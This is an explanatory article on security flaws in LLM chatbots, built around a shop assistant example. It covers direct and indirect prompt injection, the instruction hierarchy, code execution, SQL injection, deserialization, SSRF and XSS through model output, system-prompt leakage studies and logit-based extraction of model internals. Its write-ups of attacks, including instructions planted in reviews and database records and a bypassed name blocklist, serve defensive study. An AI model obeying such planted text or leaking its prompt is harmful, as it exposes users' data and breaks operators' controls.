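# Security vulnerabilities of LLM-based chatbots: functions, settings and connections to outside resources

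## What is a chatbot application made of, and where can an outsider reach it?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot application consists of an LLM, the code that feeds it text and acts on its output, the settings, the stored conversations, the tools and the window that people type into. ChatGPT and the help window on a shop's website are examples. Both can handle private data, and text from strangers can reach the model in both by several routes. Some of the resulting security weaknesses are old ones from web programming, while others come from the way language models process text.

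Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define the system even more broadly to include safety policies, monitoring and the human operators. They do this because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in one that can write to a database, so nobody can judge the danger from the model alone.

### The path of one message

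Suppose a camping gear shop has a chatbot on its website. A customer who ordered a tent last week asks the chatbot whether the tent has shipped and whether it will keep out heavy rain.

The browser sends the question to the shop's application server, along with details of the visit, such as the page on the screen and proof that the customer has logged in. The shop wrote the chat window, but it runs on the customer's machine, and a customer with some skill can send the server a request that the window would never have produced. Because the customer could have altered any part of the request, the server has to check whatever matters.

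Ordinary web requests contain no record of earlier ones, so some program has to store the conversation history. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of the add-on chatbots that website owners install, found three common arrangements: the server stores the history, the model's provider stores it, or the browser stores it and sends it back with every new question. In the third arrangement, the customer supplies both the new question and the record of what the assistant supposedly said before.

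Next the server assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The system prompt goes in ahead of the conversation. It holds the developer's standing instructions, which are to be polite, stick to camping gear and never promise a discount above ten percent. The server adds descriptions of the available tools, the history and the new question. For the part about rain, it also performs retrieval, which means it searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the context. The shop filled that store with a program that copies text from its own product pages. Kaya and colleagues tried several such programs and found that they mostly strip out the page layout and keep all the visible text. On the tent's page, that text includes both the shop's specification and the reviews that strangers wrote underneath. The two may look much alike in the context,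 although the shop can vouch only for the specification.

The model, which usually runs on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, now processes the context. It cannot query the shop's order database directly, but it can produce a tool call, a structured request that the application run a function, in this case an order lookup. *Web LLM attacks*, a guide from PortSwigger, which makes security-testing software, describes the steps. The model returns the inputs for the function, the application runs the function, and the application then calls the model again with the result appended as a new message. The shop's code relies on those inputs, although the model derived them from something the customer typed. The customer may not know that any call took place, so PortSwigger recommends asking the customer for confirmation before the call.

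Most of the tool result is the shop's own data, which shows that the order was dispatched on Tuesday and is due on Friday. The result may also contain text from someone outside the shop, such as a courier's note or a gift message. The model reads the result along with the earlier context, then either calls another tool or writes its answer. The server sends the answer to the browser, which displays it. The customer reasonably believes the answer because it appears under the shop's name.

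### Message roles and the single stream of text

Every message in the context has a message role, a label showing who sent it and how much authority it has. The usual roles are system, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, adds a developer role that ranks between system and user. OpenAI keeps the system role for itself, so the shop would send its system prompt to an OpenAI model as a developer message.

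The application, not the model, attaches these role labels, so they are only as reliable as the code that attaches them. OpenAI's service has a legitimate feature that lets developers send assistant messages no model wrote.

The model itself does not separate the roles either. Software converts the whole context, labels included, into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares models with databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for nearly thirty years attackers have typed fragments of it into web forms, hoping that a careless program would pass them on as commands. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command apart from the data so that the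 database engine cannot run the data as a command, whatever it contains. Because a language model has no such separation, David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source works on the model as an instruction, will never have a complete fix of that kind.

A second channel would not fully separate instructions from data, because whether a sentence is an instruction depends on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates this with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and an email that the model fetches with a tool. The same email is plain information in one context and implies a directive to share the details in another. The shop faces the same problem with a courier's note that asks the reader to ring the depot. The note is data if the customer wanted to know what it said, but an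 instruction if the customer asked the assistant to do whatever the courier needs.

### What the instruction hierarchy restores

Model makers try to put the distinction back by training. The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, is training that makes a model give priority to system messages over user messages, and to user messages over tool results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as an operation on sets. Start with the set $A_0$ of all possible answers and go down the roles, beginning with the one that has the most authority. If $S_k$ is the set of answers that would satisfy the instructions of the $k$-th role, the answers still allowed after that role are

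$$A_k = A_{k-1} \cap S_k,$$

provided that this intersection contains at least one answer. If it contains none, the model ignores the conflicting instructions and $A_k$ stays the same as $A_{k-1}$.

The shop caps discounts at ten percent, so the chatbot can choose only among answers that offer ten percent or less. If the customer asks for a short reply, the chatbot chooses from the short answers in that set. If the customer demands half off, no answer in the set complies, so the chatbot disregards the demand.

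This rule applies only when instructions openly conflict. Suppose a review of the tent includes an instruction for AI assistants to recommend a certain brand of groundsheet. The system prompt does not forbid this and the customer has not mentioned groundsheets, so there is no conflict and the instruction stands. The *Model Spec* is stricter. It gives tool results and quoted text no authority by default, and the model should treat any instruction in them as information.

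A message with more authority can give some of it to quoted text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer message for a shop rules out free shipping and quotes a customer's saved preferences, which it lets the assistant use only for style. The preferences are to include a thank-you line and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant responds correctly by including the thank-you line and refusing free shipping. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no changes to the order of authority.

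Training can make a model follow these rules more often, but not always. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, against a second model that repeatedly wrote lower-ranking messages designed to make it break a higher-ranking rule, while a short program graded each reply. Robustness, the share of replies that kept to the higher-ranking rule, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average over 16 benchmarks. It rose from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers who adapted their attempts to the model, so about one attempt in eight still worked, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The training made no difference on conflicts between system and developer messages. It also slightly worsened the model's performance in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

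There is also reason to doubt that models rely on role labels when the label and the text disagree. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical web text under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only from the labels. When they tested text whose style suggested one role and whose label stated another, the internal activity mostly matched the style. Attacks also succeeded more often where the measured confusion was high. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

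Models also learn a fixed set of fewer than five privilege levels, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), and it is unclear whether they can generalise to more. The camping shop would like finer distinctions, because its own specification, a stranger's review and the courier's note could all reach the model under the tool label, and the shop does not trust them equally.

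### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Four parties can influence a conversation with the shop's assistant: the provider that trained the model, the developer (the shop), the user, and any outside source whose text enters the context. The common attacks are named according to which of these parties is working against which.

In direct prompt injection, the chatbot's own user sends input that overrides what the developer intended. For example, a customer might persuade the assistant to offer a tent at half price, or a visitor might get it to write computer code at the shop's expense, even though writing code breaks none of the provider's safety rules.

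In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in outside content that the chatbot reads while serving someone else. The review with the groundsheet line is a mild case. Its writer doesn't have to open the chat window, and the customer who gets the slanted advice has done nothing unusual.

In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model past its provider's safety rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. The only parties needed are the user and the provider.

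Willison (2024), a programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", applies it only to applications in which the developer has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Kaya and colleagues draw much the same line between prompt injection and jailbreaking by counting the parties involved, three in the first and two in the second. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be a kind of prompt injection, or the goal of one. The distinction also blurs when one company is both provider and developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. It is still useful to a shop that rents someone else's model, because the provider can train the model to refuse requests for weapons, but only the shop knows what discount it meant to offer. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, ranked prompt injection first among risks to LLM applications for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt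 Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

### Entry and exit points

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send data to it or receive data from it. PortSwigger advises testers to start by listing a chatbot's direct and indirect inputs, then the data and functions the model can access. The shop assistant's list has five entries.

| Point | What it covers in the shop | What can come in | What can go out |
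|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | The code that builds the context, runs tool calls and displays answers | Model output, which may repeat a stranger's text | Web content for the browser, commands for other programs |
| Settings | System prompt, choice of model, degree of randomness, list of enabled tools | Changes by anyone who can open the settings page | The system prompt, if the model repeats it |
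| Request data | The question, the conversation history, details of the visit | Whatever the customer's machine sends | The reply |
| Outside content | Product pages, reviews, help documents, other websites | Text by people who are not in the conversation | Requests to outside websites for pages or images |
| Tools and apps | Order lookup, calendar, messaging and other services | Tool results and tool descriptions | Inputs to each service, and actions such as a refund |

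Different people can reach different parts of the application. An ordinary visitor controls the request data. Someone who posts a review controls a little of the outside content, and a shop employee or contractor may be able to edit the settings. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly sort attackers by what they can access, and warn that one person can move from one kind of access to another. An attack can also enter through one part and cause harm through another, as when text in a review causes harm through a tool.

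### Weaknesses in the model and weaknesses in the application

Suppose a customer asks the assistant for somebody else's order. The system prompt forbids this, but the customer is persuasive, so the model produces the tool call, and a stranger's name and address appear in the chat window. The model followed the customer's request over the developer's instructions, which is a weakness in the model that the provider may reduce with better training. The order lookup also returned the record without checking whether the customer had a right to see it. That is a weakness in the application, and it would exist even if the shop didn't use a language model.

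Only the missing access check has a dependable remedy. PortSwigger advises developers to treat every function that a model can call as though the public could call it directly, and to put access checks in the service behind the function instead of relying on the model to restrict its own calls. The service then returns an error even if a customer persuades the model to make a call that the customer isn't authorized to make.

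David C calls the model in such cases a "confused deputy", meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in David C's words, "inherently confusable", so it is better to limit what the model can do once confused. On this view, much of the blame for a successful prompt injection lies with an application that treated the model's output as if a firm security boundary protected it.

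A flaw in the application can also make a chatbot vulnerable even when its model works correctly. Kaya and colleagues found website chatbots whose code let visitors insert text into the context under the system label. A model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would give that text priority over the visitor's ordinary messages and all tool results.

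## What goes wrong when program code trusts the model's output?

A model's output is only text until a program acts on it. The camping shop's server may put that text into a database query, a web address or a page for the browser to display, and in each of those places some text can work as a command. Programmers learned long ago to check what visitors type before using it this way. The model's output needs checking too, since a customer's question, a stranger's review or a courier's note may have shaped it, but programmers can easily forget because the output seems to come from inside the application.

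PortSwigger uses the term "insecure output handling" for passing a model's output to other systems without enough checking. According to *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026), the model usually gives an attacker a new route to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the underlying flaw. Most of the remedies are therefore old ones, but some stop working when the model writes a whole command instead of supplying one value.

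### A list of risky functions

In an early attempt to identify risky code, Piskozub, Zhuravchak and Tolkachova (2023) of Lviv Polytechnic listed ten risky functions or features for each of Python, Java and C++, which they considered the most common languages in LLM development. Their paper, *Researching Vulnerabilities in Chatbots with LLM*, includes Python functions that run text as code, send commands to the operating system, rebuild stored objects, query databases and open web addresses. Researchers have since found serious flaws in chatbot software involving each of these types of function.

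Some other entries are misleading. The Java list gives PreparedStatement as a source of SQL injection, in which attackers slip commands into database queries. But PreparedStatement is Java's version of the parameterised query, the usual defence against this attack. It fails if the programmer pastes a customer's text into the query instead of using a placeholder, so the entry is a fair warning about misuse but bad advice if it leads anyone to avoid the feature. Six of the ten C++ entries concern memory errors, which matter in the software that runs a model but have little to do with the code that handles a chatbot's conversations.

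A list of functions only shows a reviewer where to look, because a function that runs code is harmless if only the developer's own text can reach it.

Piskozub and colleagues also compared OWASP's 2021 list of web risks with its list for LLM applications. They concluded that a chatbot needs testing against both lists because it has a web interface. They also argued, without running an experiment, that testing only from the attacker's side often misses flaws that a code review would find. A flaw found two years later in LangChain, a popular framework for building chatbots, is a good example of what they meant.

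### Running code and commands

If a program runs the model's output as code, anyone who can steer the model can choose the code. This flaw is called remote code execution. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website where the user describes a maths problem, the model writes a program to solve it, and the website runs the program. An attacker could word the problem so that the model writes code to encrypt the website's database or copy its contents.

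Many developers build on frameworks, which are ready-made code for connecting models to data and tools, so one flaw in a framework can affect many applications. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, a tool that looks for paths from user input through the model to functions that run code, then tests them with prompts. LLMSmith eventually found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, according to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports early results that also covered 51 finished applications, of which 16 were open to code execution and one to SQL injection.

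An application can run model output as code even when nobody asked the model to write a program. Microsoft (2026) described such a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its own framework, using a demonstration chatbot that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model supplied the city, and the search function pasted it into a line of Python and ran that line. With a single prompt, the researchers made the model supply code in place of a city, and the code opened the calculator program on the machine running the chatbot. The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and blocked certain names, but the researchers got around the block by using names that weren't on the list. The repaired version mainly uses lists of what is permitted, such as comparisons and arithmetic. An omission from such a list usually makes a search fail rather than letting an attacker in.

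Microsoft found a second flaw in a feature that runs code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files. The framework had a function for copying files from the sandbox to the host machine. It was meant for developers, but a mistaken label in the code made it available to the model as a tool. The function also didn't check where it put the files, so an attacker could use a prompt to place a program on the host that would run at the next login. The developers removed the label and added a check on the destination, and both flaws are now fixed.

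The standard remedy is not to run the model's output as code. If a product is meant to run code, like the maths website, the code should run in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable and gives the model no tools to escape. Operating-system commands need similar care. In 2025 the security company Snyk reported a flaw in a helper program that coding assistants use to manage Amazon cloud accounts. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain that outsiders often cannot reach such a helper directly, but could reach it through the assistant by planting an instruction in a project file.

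### Database queries and the order lookup

The camping shop can let its assistant look up orders in two ways. The model can write a database query for each question, or the developer can write one query in advance and let the model supply only the order number.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested chatbots of the first kind, built with LangChain. LangChain gave the model the user's question and a description of the database, ran the query the model wrote, and returned the result to the model to put into words. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything. With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot did whatever a user asked, including deleting a table. The researchers then added prohibitions to the prompt and found ways around them. They also planted instructions in a database record, so that another user's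 innocent question made the chatbot change the data. They ran seven attacks 30 times each using GPT-3.5. Six succeeded every time, and the seventh succeeded every time against one type of chatbot and 60% of the time against another.

Newer models are harder to manipulate. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on models available in 2026 without success, although they did not try to refine their prompts. But if a shop's chatbot can delete the customer table, the shop still depends on the model refusing every malicious request.

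A parameterised query doesn't solve this problem, because here the model writes the command itself. Pedro and colleagues tried four other defences on an online bookshop:

- A database account that can only read data prevents changes and deletions. Its permissions apply to whole tables, so it can't keep one customer out of another's records.
- Query rewriting replaces each sensitive table with the part that the current customer may see, before the database runs the model's query. This took about two milliseconds on average.
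- Loading the customer's own data into the context beforehand removes the need for a query, but uses up space in the context.
- A second model can check query results for hidden instructions. It was the slowest defence, and an attacker may be able to fool the second model as well.

Together the four defences stopped all seven attacks.

With a query written in advance, the shop needs less machinery. The developer leaves two gaps in the query. The order number $n$ comes from the model, and the customer's identity $c$ comes from the login session, which the model cannot change. The server checks that $n$ looks like an order number, and the database then returns

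$$\{\,o \in \text{Orders} : \text{number}(o) = n \ \text{ and }\ \text{customer}(o) = c\,\}.$$

An attacker with complete control over $n$ can at worst make the assistant look up the wrong one of the customer's own orders. If $n$ contains a database command, the server rejects it, and even without that check the database would only compare it with the order numbers and find no match. If $n$ is somebody else's order number, the condition on $c$ excludes that order. These restrictions make the assistant less flexible. For example, it can't look up which of a customer's orders cost the most until the developer writes another query.

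Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a 2025 case in which a company's chatbot passed order numbers to a fixed lookup that never checked who was asking. An outsider obtained other customers' email addresses and delivery details. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and nothing limited how many a visitor could try. A parameterised query would not have prevented the attack, because it needed only an ordinary order number.

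### Rebuilding stored objects

Programs often save their working objects, such as messages, as text and rebuild them later through deserialization. Deserialization is unsafe when an attacker can influence the saved text, because the text may specify what kind of object to build, and building some objects triggers actions such as contacting another server.

In December 2025 LangChain's developers disclosed a flaw of this kind, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved label. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the saving function did not neutralise this label when it appeared in ordinary data, so the loading function treated that data as a LangChain object. An attacker could use this to obtain passwords and access keys from the application's environment, which the loading function read by default.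 The most common attack route was the model's response. Prompt injection can influence the extra information attached to a response, and some LangChain features save and reload that information automatically, so a developer could be exposed without loading a file from an untrusted source.

A researcher at the security company Cyata (2025) found the flaw by reading the code. It had gone unnoticed for two and a half years in a framework with about 98 million downloads a month. The saving function lacked a step, but a reviewer looking for unsafe deserialization would naturally concentrate on loading. Someone typing into a chat window probably would not have found the flaw, which supports the argument for code review.

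LangChain's developers repaired the saving function, limited which objects the loading function will build, and stopped it from reading secrets by default. But in May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) described older parts of LangChain that still allowed too many kinds of object, and another way for data to bypass the neutralising step. Applications that reduce each incoming message to plain text before passing it to LangChain are unlikely to be exposed. The general remedy is to store untrusted data in a format that can hold only data and, if the program has to rebuild objects, to permit only the few kinds it needs.

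### Fetching web addresses

A company's server can usually reach internal services that outsiders can't. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets the server to send a request to one of those services. A chatbot with a tool for opening web addresses is an obvious target if the model can choose any address.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a ticket-shop chatbot with such a tool and an administration service that only the server itself could reach. In April 2026 they tested it with seven models. They first asked the chatbot directly, ten times each, to probe for internal services, read user records, change data with a visible reply, and change data without one. They then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt. This stopped every direct request, so they planted an instruction in a concert review.

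| Model | Direct requests that succeeded, no list (of 40) | Planted reviews that succeeded, with list (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

Without the list, the planted review worked on Llama only six times in ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that the list made the attack more effective, but they had also changed the review to say that the list had been extended. The result is better evidence that an attacker who knows a prompt's rules can word an attack to get past them. The ten attempts took place within one conversation, where earlier answers could affect later ones, so they are not independent trials.

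A more reliable remedy is for the application to build the address itself. The model supplies an event number, and the server's own code checks it and selects the address to open. Network rules can also block requests to internal addresses, and the administration service can require a login even from machines inside the company.

### Displaying the answer

A web page can contain scripts, which the browser runs with access to the visitor's session on that site. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets their own script into a page that someone else's browser displays. A chatbot is vulnerable to this if its page inserts the model's answer as web code.

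In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in DeepSeek's chat service. His prompt made the model produce a script, and the chat page ran it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain that the script could read the token that kept the user logged in, which is enough to take over an account. The danger lasts longer if the application saves the answer. For example, a script saved in a customer's conversation with the camping shop could run days later in the browser of an employee reviewing complaints.

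The usual remedy is output encoding, which replaces the characters that begin a piece of web code with harmless equivalents, so the browser shows the script as text. A chatbot that needs headings or links in its answers can use a sanitiser, which keeps a few approved kinds of formatting and removes the rest.

### How common these flaws are

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories that mention LLM-related software, published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. Code injection appeared 24 times, unsafe deserialization 22 times, cross-site scripting 19 times and SQL injection 11 times. The researchers found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. However, they selected the advisories by keyword, and 35 concerned packages unrelated to LLMs. The advisories also have no field recording whether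 an attack involves the model.

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,888 vulnerabilities linked to 230 open-source components and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only through the model. In 20 of these, a program ran code that the model had written. Seven involved database queries, seven involved tool actions, four involved displaying the model's output and three involved how a program interpreted it. The true number may be higher, because the researchers left out unclear cases. Most reported flaws in this software can therefore be exploited without manipulating the model, so ordinary updates matter as much for a chatbot as for any other program. But the 41 were unusually serious, with 51.2% rated critical.

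These flaws are also hard to find automatically. Code scanners mark untrusted input and follow it through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous function, but the code alone doesn't show how much of the input will remain in the model's output. *Agent Audit* (2026) deals with this by treating all model output as untrusted, whatever the input. PRISM, a method from *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), instead predicts whether a given part of the prompt can pass through the model to a dangerous function, which could reduce false alarms.

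Automatic repair is also difficult. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of AI models and repair tools, and 16 fixed nothing in at least one of three categories: queries, tool actions and display. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both.

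## What can a chatbot's settings give away or change?

Each time the camping shop's server sends a conversation to the model, it also sends settings that control how the model answers and what data is returned. The provider decides which settings exist, and the shop's developer normally chooses their values. If the shop's code copies a value from the browser's request instead of setting it on the server, the customer can choose that value too.

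| Setting | What it does | Who sets it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | Developer | The instructions, and any secret among them |
| Temperature | Makes the choice of words more or less random | Developer, within the provider's range | Possibly the model's internal scores, over many requests |
| Output limit | Ends a reply after a set number of tokens | Developer, up to the provider's maximum | The developer's budget, if the limit is missing or high |
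| Token probabilities | Show how likely the model considered each token | Developer, if the provider offers them | Facts about the model, and clues to hidden prompts |
| Token biases | Make chosen tokens more or less likely | Developer, if the provider offers them | Probabilities that the provider meant to withhold |
| Prompt caching | Reuses earlier work on repeated text | Provider, sometimes at the developer's request | Whether somebody else recently sent the same text |

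### Secrets in the system prompt

A system prompt usually covers the chatbot's role, its rules, the format of its answers and the limits on its tools. Some developers also put passwords or access keys in it, although OWASP warns them not to. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) defines leakage to include cases where an attacker reconstructs the meaning of the protected instructions over several questions, as well as cases where the attacker gets the exact words.

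In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested how well models keep a secret of this kind. Their project, Nevan, covered 363 text models available in October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many providers' models through one account. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code through ordinary user messages. The agent never saw the code, because a program removed it from the replies and reported only whether it had appeared. Only an exact copy counted as a leak.

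The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 50 did not reveal it, and the agent could not test the remaining 17, for example because they handled only audio. Techniques prepared in advance succeeded on 234 models, usually with a single message. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and got the code from 59 more. Roughly 2,700 final conversations steered by the researcher produced only one more leak.

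Most of the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, were among the 50 that did not leak. The slightly older GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 all leaked. This suggests progress, but many businesses use older or cheaper models, and the models that did not leak were tested only against the techniques the agent tried.

A model counted towards the 82% if it leaked once in any number of attempts, so the figure does not measure a particular attacker's chance of success. The code also had no meaning, and a model might guard something labelled as a customer's medical record more carefully, which Serpa and colleagues did not test. Including four models released after the main list was fixed, 170 of 300 leaks involved a language other than English, most often French. But the agent tried French first and moved on from each model once it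 had leaked, so the results do not show which language works best for an attacker.

Recovering a complete system prompt is a different task from recovering one code. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction works less well when prompts are longer and more structured, and when the application hides part of the model's output. The prompts extracted from commercial services in that study ran to more than 4,000 tokens. Even so, Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025, cited by Serpa and colleagues) found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build for particular purposes, were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Other researchers have collected system prompts from chatbots on live websites.

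A system prompt can help an attacker even if it contains no password. *Just Ask* (2026) describes an automated method for recovering the prompts of five working assistants. The prompt recovered from Google's Gemini CLI scored 0.872 for similarity to the real one, which is available for comparison. The recovered prompts contained the assistants' defence rules, including what their content filters covered, which an attacker could use to plan a way around those defences. In the same study, a defence designed against this kind of attack reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 18.4%.

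A system prompt is a poor place for a secret because the model has to process the prompt to follow it, and anything the model processes can affect its output. The model may also fail to follow an instruction to keep the secret.

The shop can keep the database password out of the system prompt, since the model doesn't need it. The server can store the password separately and use it to run the order lookup. The ten percent discount cap can stay in the prompt as guidance, as long as the checkout code also rejects larger discounts. The shop should leave anything it doesn't want customers to read, such as its wholesale prices, out of the prompt.

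### Temperature and the output limit

To choose the next token, a model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If one token scores 1 point higher than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. A low temperature therefore makes answers more predictable. Sampling settings such as temperature can also affect whether a model refuses a request, so one refusal in a test does not show that the model will always refuse it.

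The output limit is mainly a question of money. Providers charge by the token, and the shop pays for whatever its visitors make the chatbot write. Take an illustrative price of \$10 per million output tokens, and suppose that someone's script sends 10,000 requests that each draw a reply of 8,000 tokens. The cost is

$$10{,}000 \times 8{,}000 \times \frac{\$10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$800.$$

With a limit of 500 tokens per reply, the same 10,000 requests cost at most \$50. A reply can still be several paragraphs long, which is plenty for a question about a tent.

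The output limit controls only part of the shop's spending. The shop also pays for the text that the model reads, and a chatbot that uses tools may call the model several times to answer one question. An attacker can also send more requests. The shop therefore also needs a limit on requests per visitor and a ceiling on total spending. A very low output limit cuts off legitimate answers in the middle.

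### How token probabilities reveal the inside of a model

Some providers let developers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They may also let developers add a bias to the score of a chosen token, for example to stop the model from using an unwanted word. A visitor to the shop's website would not normally see either feature. The attacker is usually a paying customer of the provider, and the information at risk belongs mostly to the provider, which may treat the size and design of its models as trade secrets.

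The leak comes from the last step of the calculation. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and that, just before scoring them, it has reduced the whole context to 4,096 internal values, $h_1, \dots, h_{4096}$. In most models the final layer computes the list of scores, $z$, as

$$z = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_{4096} w_{4096}.$$

Each $w_k$ is a list of 100,000 numbers fixed by training. Only the 4,096 internal values change with the context, so every list of scores the model can produce is a mixture of the same 4,096 lists. These score lists therefore lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, even though each has 100,000 entries.

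For example, a model might have three tokens and two internal values. Each list of scores is then a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. Two lists that point in different directions are enough to determine the plane, and every later list is a combination of those two. Similarly, once someone has collected enough lists from a large model, new ones stop adding directions. The number of directions equals the number of internal values, called the model's width. The lists also reveal the final layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

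Probabilities are almost as useful as scores because, at a temperature of 1, the difference between the logarithms of two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. Providers showed only the few most likely tokens, but a developer could use a token bias to raise an unlikely token's score by a known amount so that it appeared among them.

Two groups reported the weakness at about the same time. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than \$20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the final layer of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about \$2,000, but did not try it.

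Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at 4,096, although they measured it at between 4,600 and 4,650. They chose the lower figure because widths are usually powers of two and because faulty outputs would push the measurement up. Their estimate is plausible but partly a guess.

OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing token biases stops the known methods but takes away a useful feature. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting developers ban tokens but not adjust their scores in other ways, or refusing requests that use biases and probabilities together, since having both made the attack ten times cheaper. They warned that other settings, including an unrestricted temperature, might leak scores too.

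The attack recovered only one of the model's many layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others and no immediate practical consequences. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers might want to leave the feature available, because customers could use it to check whether a provider had changed its model without telling them.

Chen and Gong's *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) showed that rounding errors from adding biases to token scores can reveal information about the original scores that exact probabilities would hide. This can happen even if the service returns only the chosen token. In their tests, subtracting the highest score before adding the biases removed the leak.

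### Recovering hidden prompts from probabilities

Token probabilities also depend on the prompt, so they can reveal something about text the user cannot see. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities the target model produced while writing its answer. Earlier work had used only the first token's probabilities. Later tokens help because a model often draws on different parts of its prompt as it writes.

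The limit on dimensions made this affordable because a full list of probabilities contains only as much information as the model's internal values. The attacker therefore needs only slightly more probabilities than there are internal values. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would mean about 4,600 per token of the answer instead of about 100,000.

The method exactly recovered 51% of ordinary test prompts from Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 Meta model that anyone can download, compared with 23% for the best earlier method based on probabilities. On a separate set of requests for code, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method of any kind. It recovered only 33% of the ordinary prompts from the newer Llama 3 Instruct.

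System prompts were much harder to recover. The method scored 89 out of 100 on ordinary prompts to Llama 2 Chat, but only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts. The score measures how many tokens the recovered and original texts share. Extra training on 50 examples from each collection raised the system prompt scores to 51 and 44. Nazir and colleagues think chat models are harder to attack because their training discourages them from repeating their instructions.

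The method works only if the attacker can obtain the probabilities. The camping shop can prevent that by having its server pass on only the text of each answer. Showing a few probabilities is less safe. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that scores for the 20 most likely tokens were enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the question had not asked about.

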